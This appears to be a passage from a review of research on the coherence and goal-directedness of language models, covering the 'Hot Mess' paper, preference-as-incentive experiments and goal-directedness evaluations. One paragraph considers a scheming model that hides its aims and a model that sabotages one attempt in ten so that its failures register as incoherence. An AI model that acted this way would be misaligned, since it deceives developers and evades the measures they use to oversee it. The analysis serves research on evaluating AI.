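
The table below applies a squared-error version to one question with four possible answers. A wrong answer has an error of 2, because it gives 1 to an option that should have 0 and 0 to the option that should have 1.

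| Answers to the question | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Guesses evenly among all four | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise guesses among the other three | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 93% |

The model in the third row counts as highly incoherent, even though it makes only one kind of mistake, because the measure includes the variation between right and wrong answers. When a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of attempts it gets right. A model that always picks the first option scores zero.

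Hägele and colleagues sum the variance and the error over all questions before dividing, so a model that is always right on most questions and always wrong on the rest also scores zero. Their main results use another measure of error, but they report the same qualitative pattern with squared error.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and fixing software bugs. On tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, more of their error came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning or more actions than the median had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

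Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions it was about the same or higher, with a good deal of noise. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models made smaller errors, and their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

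Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, as expected from statistics. Averaging is easy with exam questions, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't go back and average over other attempts. The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable goal.

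### The dispute over the Hot Mess paper

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this conclusion depends on confusing the technical meaning of "incoherence" with the ordinary one. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, almost all its error comes from variance, yet it hardly ever fails and could pursue a goal very effectively. RobertM also thinks the "Hot Mess" paper emphasises the wrong results on model size. He argues that in most experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and that for the Gemma 3 models error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

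In replies under RobertM's post, the researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the researchers revised the accompanying blog post. They still maintained that larger models don't reliably have less error-incoherence, and that it rises with intelligence in two of the paper's three main comparisons. Those two are the imitation of a mathematical program and a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, organisations, people and AI models by intelligence, while another group ranked them by coherence. The third comparison, which uses ordinary language models on exam questions, gave mixed results.

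The survey may also have measured several things at once. A commenter observed that Google is probably less well coordinated than when it had ten employees, though it can do far more. An entity may waste a larger share of its potential as it grows and still become much better at getting what it wants. In forecasting the danger of AI, a system's total ability would usually matter more than the share it wastes.

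RobertM also objects that the paper assumes away a scheming AI, which would hide its aims. One of the researchers answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. That holds if the model acts on its aim in most attempts. A model that sabotages one attempt in ten, always in the same way, matches the third row of the table and would count as 90 per cent incoherent. An aim that the score doesn't track can also look like noise. A model that aims only to finish quickly may guess, for example, so its wrong answers will vary even though its aim stays the same.

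*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long argument can support more. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The researchers could test this explanation by having people judge how many answers an argument of each length can support, then comparing questions where that number is the same.

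The correlation between longer work and more variable failure is useful to anyone who supervises these systems. But it is weak evidence about whether they are utility maximisers, because a maximiser that is indifferent between two wrong answers can alternate between them, and a broken program that always prints "A" is perfectly consistent. The measure is evidence about goal-directedness only when the researchers have chosen a target that would reveal the goal.

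### Preferences as incentives

A model that values an outcome should presumably work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first used forced choices to fit utilities for policies and for saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

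The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Other language models, which were not shown these outcomes, judged which of the two texts was better.

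| Difference between the prompts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from the 50 per cent expected by chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. The other rows make mundane explanations less likely. The models could write better when asked to, the judges could see the difference, and the models didn't simply ignore the promised consequence, since they wrote worse when the cause was harmful.

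A utility maximiser might write equally well in both cases if it didn't believe the sponsor's promise. The effect of harmful causes doesn't settle whether models believe it, since training may have taught them to respond badly to harmful requests either way. The experiment would be more convincing if the model had seen earlier promises kept. The result does refute the simple hypothesis that the model believes the prompt and its fitted utilities determine its effort. It also fits the view that coherence can be limited to one kind of task.

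Preferences may predict other behaviour better. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Giving advice and refusing are closer to answering the original questions than doing tasks is, because in both the model evaluates something that a prompt describes.

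A decision depends on beliefs as well as preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) sets out a method in which researchers ask a model for its probabilities, record its decisions and estimate how bad it considers each kind of mistake. For example, if a model thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a patient is ill and recommends treatment, it acts as though missing an illness is at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as treating a healthy person. The researchers can then check whether its other decisions fit this ratio and whether it reports the ratio correctly when asked about its aims. Using the stated probabilities prevents an observer from explaining away a strange decision by assuming the model held a strange belief, though the model may not report its beliefs accurately.

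### Pursuing an assigned goal

Developers usually give a model a goal, so researchers can also ask how fully it pursues that goal. A low score on a task doesn't answer this, because the model may lack the ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore define goal-directedness relative to a model's abilities, and test whether the model uses them on tasks that require several together.

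Everitt and colleagues measure how goal-directed a model is by how fully it uses its abilities on a task. Suppose separate tests of each step show that a model could score 80 on a whole job, but it scores 60. It is less goal-directed than a weaker model that could score only 40 and does. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

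The measure requires no fitted utilities, because the experimenter supplies the goal, and it can clearly fail. Its weak point is the prediction of what a model could have done. Keeping track of a long job may be a separate ability that tests of the individual steps could miss. A model that lacked this ability would then be mistaken for one that was unwilling to pursue the goal.

Changing the task helps with this problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures an agent's abilities and then alters its environment. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks where it had to reach one goal to reach another. This is good evidence of goal-directedness in the intuitive sense. However, the agent was sensitive to cues that resembled a goal but were irrelevant to its task. Assuming that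 it pursues only its assigned goal would therefore lead to wrong predictions when such a cue is present.
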